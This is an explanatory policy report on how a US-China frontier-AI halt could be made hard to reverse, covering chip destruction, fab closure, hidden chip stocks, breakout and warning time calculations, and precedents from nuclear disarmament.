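# Irreversibility measures to lengthen the time needed to rebuild frontier AI

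## What rebuilding frontier AI takes, and what irreversibility means

An irreversibility measure is a step in a disarmament agreement that makes it slow, costly and visible for a party to take back what it has given up. Nuclear, missile and chemical disarmament have included such measures, but for artificial intelligence they have only been proposed. To see the problem the proposals address, suppose two rival states agree to halt frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models of the day and the capacity to train them. Each switches off its data centers and puts the processors in a warehouse. The processors still work, the engineers still live nearby, and the data centers are still connected to power. Either state could resume training within weeks, and each knows the other could too.

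A halt of that kind depends on how each government reads the other's intentions. A government that fears the other will restart has a reason to prepare its own restart, and from outside those preparations look much like a restart. Irreversibility measures are meant to ease this problem by making a restart slower and easier to detect early. Candidates include destroying processors instead of storing them, dismantling data centers, capping chip production, dispersing research teams and deleting trained models. Since a state can rebuild almost anything it has built before, given enough time and money, irreversibility is a matter of degree. A measure is more irreversible if undoing it would take longer, cost more and be more visible.

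### The parts of a frontier project

An AI chip is a processor specialized for training and running AI models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) used in data centers. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, Google and Amazon design chips for their own use, and Huawei is the leading Chinese designer. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, puts the mid-2025 price of Nvidia's H100, then one of the most common AI chips, at about $30,000. The paper favors a worldwide halt and calls its own ideas first drafts, so its estimates need some caution, though the chip's price is hardly in dispute. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two. "Compute", or computing power, can mean either installed hardware, measured in H100-equivalents,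 or the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the hardware performs.

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Samsung and Intel also run advanced fabs, and SMIC makes chips for Huawei in China on older equipment. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Printing the finest chip patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each machine weighs about 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The If Anyone Builds It page estimates that replicating the whole supply chain would probably take more than a decade, even for a technologically advanced country. That estimate is for a country that starts without the supply chain. A country that still has working fabs, or a supplier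 willing to sell to it, can order replacements for destroyed chips and wait for delivery. Destroying chips therefore delays rebuilding much longer if the country has also lost its fabs and suppliers.

How far China could rebuild from its own resources is disputed. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that Chinese producers are "probably many years behind", though he was defending American chip restrictions at the time. The same interview also contained a sign to the contrary. Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip they may buy under license, because China is trying to build its own supply chain.

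A cluster is a large number of AI chips joined by a fast network so that they can train one model together. The network's links and switches are called the interconnect, and Nvidia and Broadcom make much of this equipment. The largest data centers of August 2025 held hundreds of thousands of chips, and training a leading model occupied them for months. At the H100's price, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion, not including the building. Each chip draws a little over a kilowatt, about as much as an average American home, so 100,000 need roughly 120 megawatts. That much power requires heavy transmission lines and a large cooling plant, and satellites can detect both the buildings and their heat.

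The If Anyone Builds It page considers whether a state could hide such a site, using the example of Cheyenne Mountain, the American command bunker in Colorado. The bunker's diesel generators could probably run about 10,000 advanced chips, burning about one tank truck of fuel a day. Running 200,000 chips would take twenty trucks a day. The page concludes that governments could find every relevant data center, so long as a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips to train. That conclusion depends on the threshold, and the page acknowledges that better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. Power and heat also reveal only chips that are running. A hidden stock, meaning chips that a party keeps and does not declare, uses no power in storage and can be spread across many places.

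Skilled people are harder to count than chips. The same page estimates that hundreds or low thousands of people can improve AI algorithms, based on the staff of the top companies, but adds that the figure could be much higher because the world has tens of millions of software engineers. In late 2026 the best-known teams work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and at firms such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. A frontier project also needs people who can keep a very large cluster running, and that skill may be as scarce as research talent. A government can move these people to other work, but they keep their knowledge.

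The last part of a project is its files: the training code, the data, and the model weights, which are the numbers set by training that make up the model. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, so a state that had kept its weights could have its old model working again well before it could train a new one. The old model could also do some of the work of the missing people. The If Anyone Builds It page describes the automation of AI research as a future possibility, but as of late 2026 the leading laboratories already use their models for part of that work.

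### Breakout, warning and response

Rebuilding time is the time a state needs to restore the AI capacity it gave up, counted from the decision to rebuild. It is usually shorter than the combined time of the separate tasks, because many of them can run in parallel. It depends on the critical path, the sequence of dependent steps that takes the longest. For example, a cluster cannot start running until its chips arrive, and a fab cannot make those chips until it has machines, but the state can recruit engineers in the meantime.

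Breakout time runs from the decision to break an agreement to the moment when the state reaches the capability that the agreement forbids. Warning time is the part of it that remains once the others have detected the violation. Response time is what the others need to agree on an answer and carry it out. An example with invented figures, for a state that has kept its chips in a warehouse, puts these on one line:

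- Day 0: the government decides to break the halt.
- Day 30: inspectors discover that chips have left the warehouse.
- Day 60: the cluster is running again. Rebuilding time was 60 days.
- Day 150: the state finishes training the forbidden model. Breakout time was 150 days, and warning time was 120.
- Day 210: the other states, which needed 180 days to confirm the finding and agree on sanctions, put them into force. They are 60 days late.

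Better surveillance alone would not save this agreement. If a camera had caught the first truck on day 1, the other parties would have had 149 days of warning but would still have needed 180 to respond. Suppose instead that the state had destroyed its chips and needed 500 days to obtain and install replacements. Its breakout time would rise to 590 days. Even if inspectors noticed nothing until day 300, the other parties would have 290 days to respond, well over the 180 they need. A large enough hidden stock of chips would eliminate this gain, because the state would not have to wait for replacements.

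The example assumes that the injured party responds with something like sanctions, but it might instead restart its own program. If both sides have destroyed their chips and need 500 days to replace them, the injured party trails the violator by exactly as long as it took to notice the violation. Lengthening the rebuilding time for both sides leaves more time for diplomacy before either rebuilds frontier AI, but only faster detection shortens the lag. The value of irreversibility therefore depends partly on how the parties intend to respond to cheating, which a treaty may well not specify.

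### From switched off to destroyed

Disarmament measures range from those a party can undo in an afternoon to those that would take years to undo. The table shows this range for AI chips. Its durations are rough orders of magnitude, because no state has yet taken any of these steps with AI chips under an agreement.

| Step | What undoing it takes | What others might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | Restoring power: hours or days | Heat and power use at known sites |
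| Stored under seal | Breaking seals, moving and reconnecting chips: weeks | Broken seals, camera images, trucks |
| Disabled | Finding and fitting the missing parts: weeks to months | Orders for parts, repair work |
| Converted | Reversing the alteration, where that is possible: months or more | Changes that a returning inspector finds |
| Destroyed | Buying or making new chips: months to years | Large purchases, a rise in fab output |
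| Means of production destroyed | Rebuilding machines and fabs first: many years | Construction, trade in chipmaking tools |

Storage under seal, which arms controllers call monitored storage, keeps intact equipment out of use through seals, cameras or inspection. It is cheap, and the owner keeps an asset worth billions. A broken seal gives early and clear evidence of a violation, but the equipment can be back in use within a few weeks. Disabling goes further by removing or damaging something the equipment needs, such as power supplies or network switches. How long the equipment stays disabled depends on how hard the part is to replace, and a party that has secretly stockpiled spares may lose only days.

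Conversion alters an item or a plant so that it can serve only permitted purposes. A fab is the natural candidate, because much of the equipment that makes AI chips also makes chips for phones. The If Anyone Builds It page says it is feasible to check that a working fab produces only chips that are not specialized for AI. The fab would keep earning money, which makes conversion easier to accept than closure. It would also keep its machines and trained staff, so inspectors would have to keep visiting for as long as the agreement lasted.

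Elimination means destroying an item by an agreed procedure so that no one can use it again for its purpose. The procedure lets the other side confirm that the right item was destroyed and can't be restored. If a state eliminates its chips while the fabs keep running, it can replace them with newly made ones. Eliminating the fabs and their machines as well would prevent this, but it would do harm far beyond AI, since telephones, cars and hospital equipment also need chips.

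A later step does not always delay rebuilding longer than an earlier one. Chips missing a part that nobody makes any more may stay out of use longer than destroyed chips whose replacements are in stock. Stored chips lose military and commercial value as newer generations appear, but under a cap on production no newer generation arrives and the stored chips remain the best available. Many plans for a halt would also let people keep using existing models, so some chips would not reach even the first step. Inspectors would then have to verify what those chips are doing, which with present hardware requires physical access to the data center. Other plans keep the compute in place and leave it open to destruction by the other side.

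### Where politics stands in December 2026

No international agreement limits the number, location or use of AI chips. Any such agreement would need the consent of the United States and China, which are still setting up talks. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which appeared before the talks of autumn 2026, called the Lima affirmation the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the US administration changed.

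President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected the first meeting to settle basic terms at most, such as what defines a frontier model. In September the two leaders met in Washington and established a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, along with a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would call for using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. A working channel could still shorten response time under some later agreement, since a government that suspects a violation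 would know whom to ask. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a post that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year. AsiaOne reported that Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement and reports more generally that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in the city that "we oppose any form of robust regulation",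 but acknowledged that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026).

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes new friction over American chip restrictions at the Shenzhen meeting. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened the restrictions again, extending them to data centers in other countries where Chinese firms rent computing power. Such export controls are the closest thing now in force to a limit on AI chips, but they are one-sided, and China never agreed to them. They also give China a motive to build the entire supply chain at home. If it succeeds, it could rebuild frontier AI after a halt without waiting for foreign suppliers.

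UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for more on November 23, when he called on member states at an AI safety summit in Barbados to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) listed shared evaluation of powerful systems and openness about serious incidents among the aims, but not a cap on hardware. Participants proposed regional pools of GPUs to give poorer countries basic computing power. There is a fair case for such pools, but they would add new sites and owners to any later count of the world's chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts still to complete and a trade truce that expires on January 10, 2027.

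## How rebuilding time and warning are calculated

To estimate rebuilding time, an analyst lists the steps a state would have to take, estimates how long each would last and marks which steps must wait for others. Project managers use such lists to finish sooner. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005) used them in *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project* to study which tasks of a weapons program an opponent with a limited budget should delay so that the program finishes as late as possible. Negotiators who choose irreversibility measures face much the same problem, because every measure has drawbacks and some add no time.

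### The critical path

In this invented example, a state has destroyed its AI chips, dismantled part of its data centers and dispersed its researchers. It needs 9 months to obtain new chips, 6 months to restore power and cooling at a site, and 5 months to reassemble a team, and it can do all three at once. Installing and testing the cluster takes another 3 months and can start only when both the chips and the site are ready. The tasks add up to 23 months, but the cluster is running after 12. Obtaining the chips and then installing and testing the cluster form the critical path, the sequence of tasks that determines the total time. Restoring the site could take up to 3 months longer, and reassembling the team up to 7 months longer, without delaying the cluster.

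| Change to the example | Rebuilding time |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Team takes 11 months instead of 5 | 12 months |
| Site takes 9 months instead of 6 | 12 months |
| Chips take 15 months instead of 9 | 18 months |
| Site takes 15 months instead of 6 | 18 months |
| Chips and site both take 15 months | 18 months |

Dispersing the team more widely makes that task six months longer but doesn't change the total. Delaying either the chips or the site adds six months to the total, and delaying both also adds six months. Delaying both is still useful because if the state gets its chips early from a secret supplier, it still has to wait for the site.

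*Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) applied the method to a state seeking the bomb, and *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* (Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2015) treated the contest as a game over the project's expected length. Real durations would be uncertain, so a path that is usually shorter would sometimes be the longest, and lengthening it would add a little expected time. In the example, this matters more for the site than for the team, because the team has more slack.

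### Replacing destroyed chips

If the fabs keep running, the chip step can be short. Suppose the stock of AI chips doubles every D months, and a state destroys a share f of its stock. Doubling means that the next D months bring in as much computing power as the state had in total before. After t months the new chips amount to 2^(t/D) − 1 times the old stock. The state is back where it started when that figure equals f, which gives:

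t = D × log₂(1 + f)

With D = 6, destroying half the stock delays the state by 3.5 months, and destroying all of it delays the state by 6 months. The second half of the chips is worth as much money as the first but adds only 2.5 months, because chip output has grown by the time the state replaces them.

A doubling time of six months is fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports on its *AI chips* page that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. The total stock has grown somewhat faster. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, a doubling time of about 7.6 months, but its growth should slow toward the pace of sales if sales keep growing at their current rate.

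The formula assumes that output keeps growing. If output instead stays at its level on the day of destruction, the time is f × D / ln 2, or about 1.44 × f × D.

| Share destroyed | Growing output, D = 6 | Growing output, D = 9 | Flat output, D = 6 | Flat output, D = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.5 months | 5.3 months | 4.3 months | 6.5 months |
| Nine tenths | 5.6 months | 8.3 months | 7.8 months | 11.7 months |
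| All | 6 months | 9 months | 8.7 months | 13 months |

Closing the fabs lengthens the rebuilding time much more than freezing their output does. No chips arrive until the fabs reopen, so that wait adds directly to the total. If reopening took two years and output then returned to its old level, replacing the whole stock at D = 9 would take 37 months instead of 13.

The formula also leaves out the retirement of old chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips typically last three to six years, but in *AI Chip Sales* it expects retirements to have only a small effect on the stock while sales grow so fast. More seriously, the formula leaves out the time needed to install delivered chips in a working cluster. It also assumes the state keeps receiving its usual share of the world's output, which it may not get once others learn of the violation. Epoch AI estimates that China has received about 10%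 of AI compute since 2022, including imports. A state that received only a quarter of its usual supply would need four times as long at flat output, or 52 months to replace everything at D = 9.

### Hidden chips

A state with a hidden stock can skip these steps. Its breakout time then depends on how long the hidden chips need for the forbidden training run:

training time = operations needed / (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization)

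An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, and a well-run cluster achieves perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents could perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. The largest known training run Epoch AI listed as of July 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The hidden chips could repeat it in about 145 days, or faster if the state trained in a lower-precision format.

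A stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents is large but plausible. By Epoch AI's figures, it matches the biggest single AI site of September 2024 and is about a seventeenth of the 1.7 million that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Hidden chips give a state a minimum capacity, which limits how long its breakout time can be. Each plan takes as long as its longest chain of steps, but a state with several possible plans can pick the fastest. If it can train on hidden chips in 145 days, its breakout time is at most 145 days, whether replacing the declared chips would take one year or five.

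The possible size of a hidden stock is uncertain. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100s could complete the same run in about two weeks. This is a worst case, since the missing chips are presumably spread among many owners in several countries.

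Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot an undisguised data center down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that size, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. The threshold is based on a single analysis, in which an image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones in its sample. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to hide.

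With 10,000 chips, the Grok 4 training run would take about four years. A state might shorten that by linking several small sites, and better algorithms would shorten it too, since halving the operations needed also halves the training time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that efficiency gains will at some point let developers pass today's frontier without big data centers.

Chips are easiest to hide before anyone has counted them. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) considers a staged declaration, in which states would report sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. Staging would help inspectors while their capacity is still growing, but according to the draft, it might also give states more opportunities to move chips to secret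 sites.

### From breakout time to warning

The other parties have enough warning only if breakout time is longer than the detection delay and their response time combined. This condition can be used to convert a requirement in days into a limit on chips. If inspectors need 60 days to find a hidden cluster once it starts running, and the other parties need 180 days to respond, breakout must take at least 240 days. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilization, the hidden stock can then be at most about 60,000 H100-equivalents.

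Destroying declared chips would therefore give enough warning only if inspectors could rule out a concealed stock of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that inspectors can't do so with full confidence today.

### How far destruction sets a program back

The restocking formula gives the time a state needs to regain its old stock. A rival may care more about how far the state is behind its old path, a lag that shrinks over time. With D = 6 and growing output, a state that loses every chip is six months behind its old path when it regains its former stock. It is 2.5 months behind one year after the loss and about half a month behind after two years, because by then its new chips far outnumber the ones it lost.

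A 2026 simulation of military strikes on AI hardware showed the same washing-out using a fuller model. It sets a target for a future training run, counted in operations and adjusted for algorithmic improvements, and projects how US and Chinese compute grows toward that target. In the simulation, algorithmic progress depends partly on compute, so losing chips also slows research. The attacker removes a share of a country's chips, once or repeatedly, and may also hit the supply chain.

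Destroying only existing chips, even 50% to 90% of them, barely delays the country in reaching the target. Destroying the advanced fabs and chip-packaging plants instead produces a peak delay almost ten times as long. This works best early, before the country has installed most of the chips it needs. Destroying both the chips and the plants does not raise the peak much, but it keeps the strike effective for longer. The delays are largest when the attacker destroys 90% of existing chips and then 90% of new ones each month. Even so, no strike in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years, and the simulation's overall estimate for such attacks is roughly one to five years.

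These figures assume that the victim keeps funding its original construction plans through the attack, so they may understate the delay if investors pull out. Unlike with bombing, inspectors could stay after agreed destruction and watch for replacements. The comparison between chips and fabs should still apply to agreed destruction, because it follows from how quickly new production replaces old stock.

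In the simulation, the victim can also respond by nationalizing its remaining chips. Giving 90% of the surviving compute to the country's leading laboratory, solely for research, nearly cancels the effect of a combined strike on chips and fabs. The same could happen after a partial cut under a treaty. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading laboratory has 15% of a country's compute and the country destroys half of its total. If the government then gives that laboratory 90% of what remains, it will have 45% of the old total, three times what it had before. Breakout time can therefore be shorter than one would expect from the percentage cut in national compute, unless the agreement also prevents the state from concentrating what is left.

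### Why the available time shrinks during a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) studies how warning changes over the life of an agreement. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that both stop improving their AI but keep installing chips. The follower is six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and by absorbing ideas that spread from the leader, though the supply of those ideas runs out as the gap closes. If the leader stood still and the follower cheated from the first day, it would take the follower 12 months to overtake the leader.

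In the model, compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. The gap between the two countries stays the same throughout the pause, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to use. It overtakes the leader in 8.61 months if it starts after one year, and in 5.74 months if it starts after two. From this time, Gan subtracts the time the leader needs to restart its own program, which is zero in the main case. Gan calls the result the response window, in which the leader must detect the violation.

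Gan then asks when monitoring can deter both countries from cheating on terms they would accept. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and the other does not respond in time. Monitoring produces findings at random, averaging m per month, so the probability that a violation goes undetected throughout a window of w months is e^(−mw). Cheating offers no gain over pausing when that probability is at most (2.5 − 1.0) / (3.2 − 1.0), or 68%, which requires m × w to be at least 0.383.

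Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 units for every expected finding per month. Cooperation raises that payoff by 1.5 units compared with racing, so neither country will accept more than 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556, expected findings per month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical window of 6.89 months. The follower's window shrinks to that length at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would lower each country's payoff by more than cooperation raises it.

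The last workable date of month 18.9 is an illustration, not a forecast, because it is sensitive to payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose as examples. Halving the cost of monitoring sustains cooperation until month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader takes two months to restart, the last workable date falls to month 10.9. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement at the baseline monitoring cost. If compute doubles every three months, the last workable date is also month 10.9, so the slower growth that Epoch AI measures should push it later than month 18.9.

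The model offers only a weak guarantee, even when its conditions hold. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats has a 68% chance of getting through the window unnoticed, so deterrence depends on governments weighing expected gains as the model assumes. The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in Gan's own calibration a leader that waits out the full 36-month pause still reaches the most advanced AI first.

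In this model, the window shrinks because both countries add chips during the pause, so an agreement that also stopped chip production would keep it from shrinking. Destroying chips helps less. Under the square-root rule, losing about 44% of its compute would cut the follower's own research speed by 25%, which Gan finds lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. The gain is small because four fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas. Halving the rate at which those ideas spread lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months.

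### Limits defined by breakout time

Under a fixed limit on chips or models, breakout time can shrink without anyone breaking the rules. A proposal from September 2026, written before that month's meeting between Trump and Xi, would instead fix the breakout time and adjust the limits to preserve it. The idea comes from the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the proposed breakout time is two to three years from what the agreement permits to dangerous capability, meaning AI that can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons.

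The margin is wide because AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment. A strong AI model helps researchers build the next one, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb does not help a state enrich the other half. The last fifth of the way to a dangerous system may therefore go faster than the fifth before it, and an estimate of breakout time could be wrong by a factor of three. With an error that large, a three-year target would still leave governments a year, which is time enough to act, while a one-year target would leave them four months.

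An agreement could meet the target with different combinations of limits. Allowing a stronger model but fewer chips might give about the same breakout time as allowing a weaker model but more chips. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the supervising body would tighten the limits. The proposal's author believes fully self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace, so freezing models and chips at today's levels would not meet the target. The parties would have to cut their compute or go back to older models, which is why the proposal suggests deleting the weights of the newest models.

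Converting a target breakout time into a number of chips requires an estimate of how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. If 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP were enough, a two-year breakout time would limit the hidden stock to about 20,000 H100-equivalents, well within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out. If the model needed ten times as much compute, the limit would be about 200,000.

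## Irreversibility as a principle of nuclear disarmament

The demand that disarmament be hard to undo comes from nuclear arms control. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (2025), a paper from the Vienna research center VCDNP, traces it to talks between Washington and Moscow in the 1990s. The two governments applied it first to missiles and other delivery vehicles, then to the uranium and plutonium from warheads. They worried that a state could take warheads off its missiles, store them, and later put them back. In Helsinki in 1997, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that a future START III treaty should include the destruction of warheads, so that neither side could raise its numbers quickly, but their governments never concluded the treaty.

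### What the NPT's members have agreed

The principle then entered the politics of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The treaty has 191 parties and recognizes the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. Article VI obliges all parties to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament. Norway and Britain pointed out in a working paper for the 2022 Review Conference that the treaty itself does not mention irreversibility. The principle comes from the review conferences, which meet about every five years and decide by consensus.

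The 2000 conference adopted thirteen "practical steps" for carrying out Article VI. The fifth calls for "the principle of irreversibility to apply to nuclear disarmament" and to related arms control and reductions. The 2010 conference went further with a 64-point action plan. In action 2, all parties commit to applying irreversibility, verifiability and transparency when they carry out their treaty obligations. Action 17 covers fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. It encourages the parties to develop binding verification arrangements, under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for the irreversible removal of fissile material that nuclear-weapon states no longer need for military purposes.

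The three principles depend on each other. If a state declares 100 warheads and destroys them all under inspection, nobody can restore those 100. But if it began with 120, it is still a nuclear power. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a working paper in March 2026 that treats transparency as the foundation of the other two.

The 2026 Review Conference ended on May 22 without an outcome document, the third in a row to do so, and therefore added nothing to the agreed texts. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the impasse largely to a sentence about Iran that the United States insisted on keeping and Iran refused to accept.

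One draft paragraph reaffirmed irreversibility and the other two principles, with a specific reference to Article VI. Russia objected that the principles should apply to every obligation under the treaty, according to an automatic transcript of the May 18 session (United Nations, *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation*, 2026). Iran wanted the paragraph to stress the nuclear-weapon states. Russia's wording was close to that of 2010, but it would have applied the duty to all 191 parties, when only five of them have arsenals to give up.

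The text's preamble then shrank from 19 paragraphs in the second revision to 7 in the third (Elbahtimy, 2026, *One Day To Go*). By the final version, negotiators had removed or weakened the language on dismantling or converting fissile-material plants, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Rauf (2026), a former IAEA official and harsh critic of the nuclear powers, noted in *The Bomb Wins Again* that the late drafts no longer reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010 but merely recalled them. Elbahtimy (2026) was more measured in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, but also found that many states without nuclear weapons blamed the deletions on lobbying by states that have them.

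Most states that support the principle have no nuclear weapons to dismantle. Thirty states backed Norway's *Joint Statement on the principle of Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* in April 2025, and 39 backed Norway's statement of the same title at the 2026 conference. Britain was the only nuclear-armed state in either group.

### Why no treaty defines it

Texts adopted by consensus tend to be vague. A definition of irreversibility precise enough to be useful would settle, for instance, whether a warhead in storage counts as disarmed, and each nuclear-weapon state could then fail to meet it. The 2000 and 2010 texts are also political commitments, so no court or inspectorate has to apply them.

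Negotiators of working treaties have managed without a general definition of irreversibility by writing procedures for particular items, such as how to cut up a missile of a given type. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons does use the term, requiring any nuclear-armed state that joins to agree to a plan for the "verified and irreversible elimination" of its program. The treaty leaves the details of that plan to later negotiation, and nobody has had to work them out because none of its 99 parties has nuclear weapons.

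Norway and Britain have tried to fill the gap by sponsoring a dialogue at Wilton Park (2024), a British conference center, on technical, legal, normative and political criteria for irreversibility. They hoped to bring the results to the 2026 conference.

### Two accounts of irreversibility

The first detailed study was *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011), from VERTIC, a London organization that specializes in treaty verification. It defined irreversibility by the cost and difficulty of rearming. A University of York summary describes this account as a spectrum of time, cost and difficulty, on which deeper and wider disarmament is harder to reverse. This is the sense of irreversibility that applies most directly to AI chips and fabs, because it can be measured in months and money.

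Other writers use a lower standard, under which a step is irreversible enough if a state cannot reverse it without other states noticing. This standard requires detection but not time to respond, so equipment stored under a reliable seal would meet it.

*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) broadened the VERTIC approach using research on how societies build and abandon large technologies. Ritchie treats a nuclear weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, institutions and meanings, and disarmament as the "unmaking" of that network. On Ritchie's account, much of the complex remains if a state destroys every warhead but keeps its weapons laboratories and nuclear command, and its public still associates the bomb with national standing. Unmaking the complex would also mean letting practical skills erode, changing how people think about the weapons, and setting up new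 bodies to manage the complex's end.

Of Ritchie's additions, lost skills and closed institutions lengthen the time a state needs to rearm once it decides to. Changed attitudes make that decision less likely, or at least harder to reach without a public dispute. This second effect could be more valuable, but inspectors cannot measure it, and a new government may not share its predecessor's attitudes.

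### What a state can give up

| Element | What makes it hard to restore | How others could check | What may survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | Taking them apart and destroying the shape of the cores | Seals, cameras, radiation measurements | Undeclared warheads; material from the cores |
| Fissile material | Diluting uranium; irradiating or burying plutonium | Weighing, sampling, flow meters, IAEA inspection | Undeclared stocks |
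| Production plants | Cutting up equipment; converting the site | Visits, satellite images, dust samples | Civil plants with similar equipment |
| Know-how | Ending design work and moving staff | Staff records, interviews | Documents and memory |
| Law | Treaty obligations and national bans | Published texts | The right to withdraw or repeal |

Warheads are the hardest of the physical items to inspect, because an inspector who could examine one freely would learn how to build it. Researchers have therefore designed detectors with an "information barrier". These detectors measure radiation from a closed container and display only whether the contents match an agreed profile. No US-Russian treaty has yet put warhead dismantling under any kind of inspection.

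Plants are easier to monitor. France stopped making fissile material for weapons in the 1990s and began dismantling its plants at Marcoule and Pierrelatte, which takes several decades. It later let foreign diplomats and experts tour the sites. But France still enriches uranium and separates plutonium for civil purposes, so it could resume production for weapons sooner than the state of those two sites suggests. Other countries can also resume production. Rauf reports that the United States plans to produce highly enriched uranium again by 2030 and that China restarted plutonium separation in 2026.

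Law is the easiest item in the table to check and the quickest to undo. A party can leave the NPT on three months' notice. Russia revoked its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2023 with a vote in parliament and a presidential signature. A legal ban still has some value as a warning, since a government that wants to break it openly has to say so.

### Uranium and plutonium

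The largest success with fissile material began in 1993, when Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from warheads and sell it to the United States as reactor fuel. By the usual estimate, this was enough for 20,000 warheads. Weapons uranium is about 90% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and power reactors need less than 5%. Russian plants mixed the weapons uranium with a much larger amount of slightly enriched uranium. American monitors visited the plants, and American instruments on the pipes measured the uranium's flow and enrichment. The monitors did not watch Russia take the warheads apart. The last shipment arrived in December 2013.

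Dilution alone would have been a fairly weak barrier. Making a kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium takes about 190 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Starting from reactor fuel at 4.4%, it takes roughly 45 to 60, depending on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste. Russia had a large enrichment industry, so if it had kept the diluted uranium, it could have turned it back into weapons material with a quarter to a third of the original effort. The dilution became practically irreversible because the fuel left Russia and American reactors burned it.

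The agreement eliminated a great deal of material, the buyer could check that this had happened, and the seller made a profit. But Russia kept several hundred tonnes of highly enriched uranium, so the agreement did little to lengthen the time Russia would need to build more warheads.

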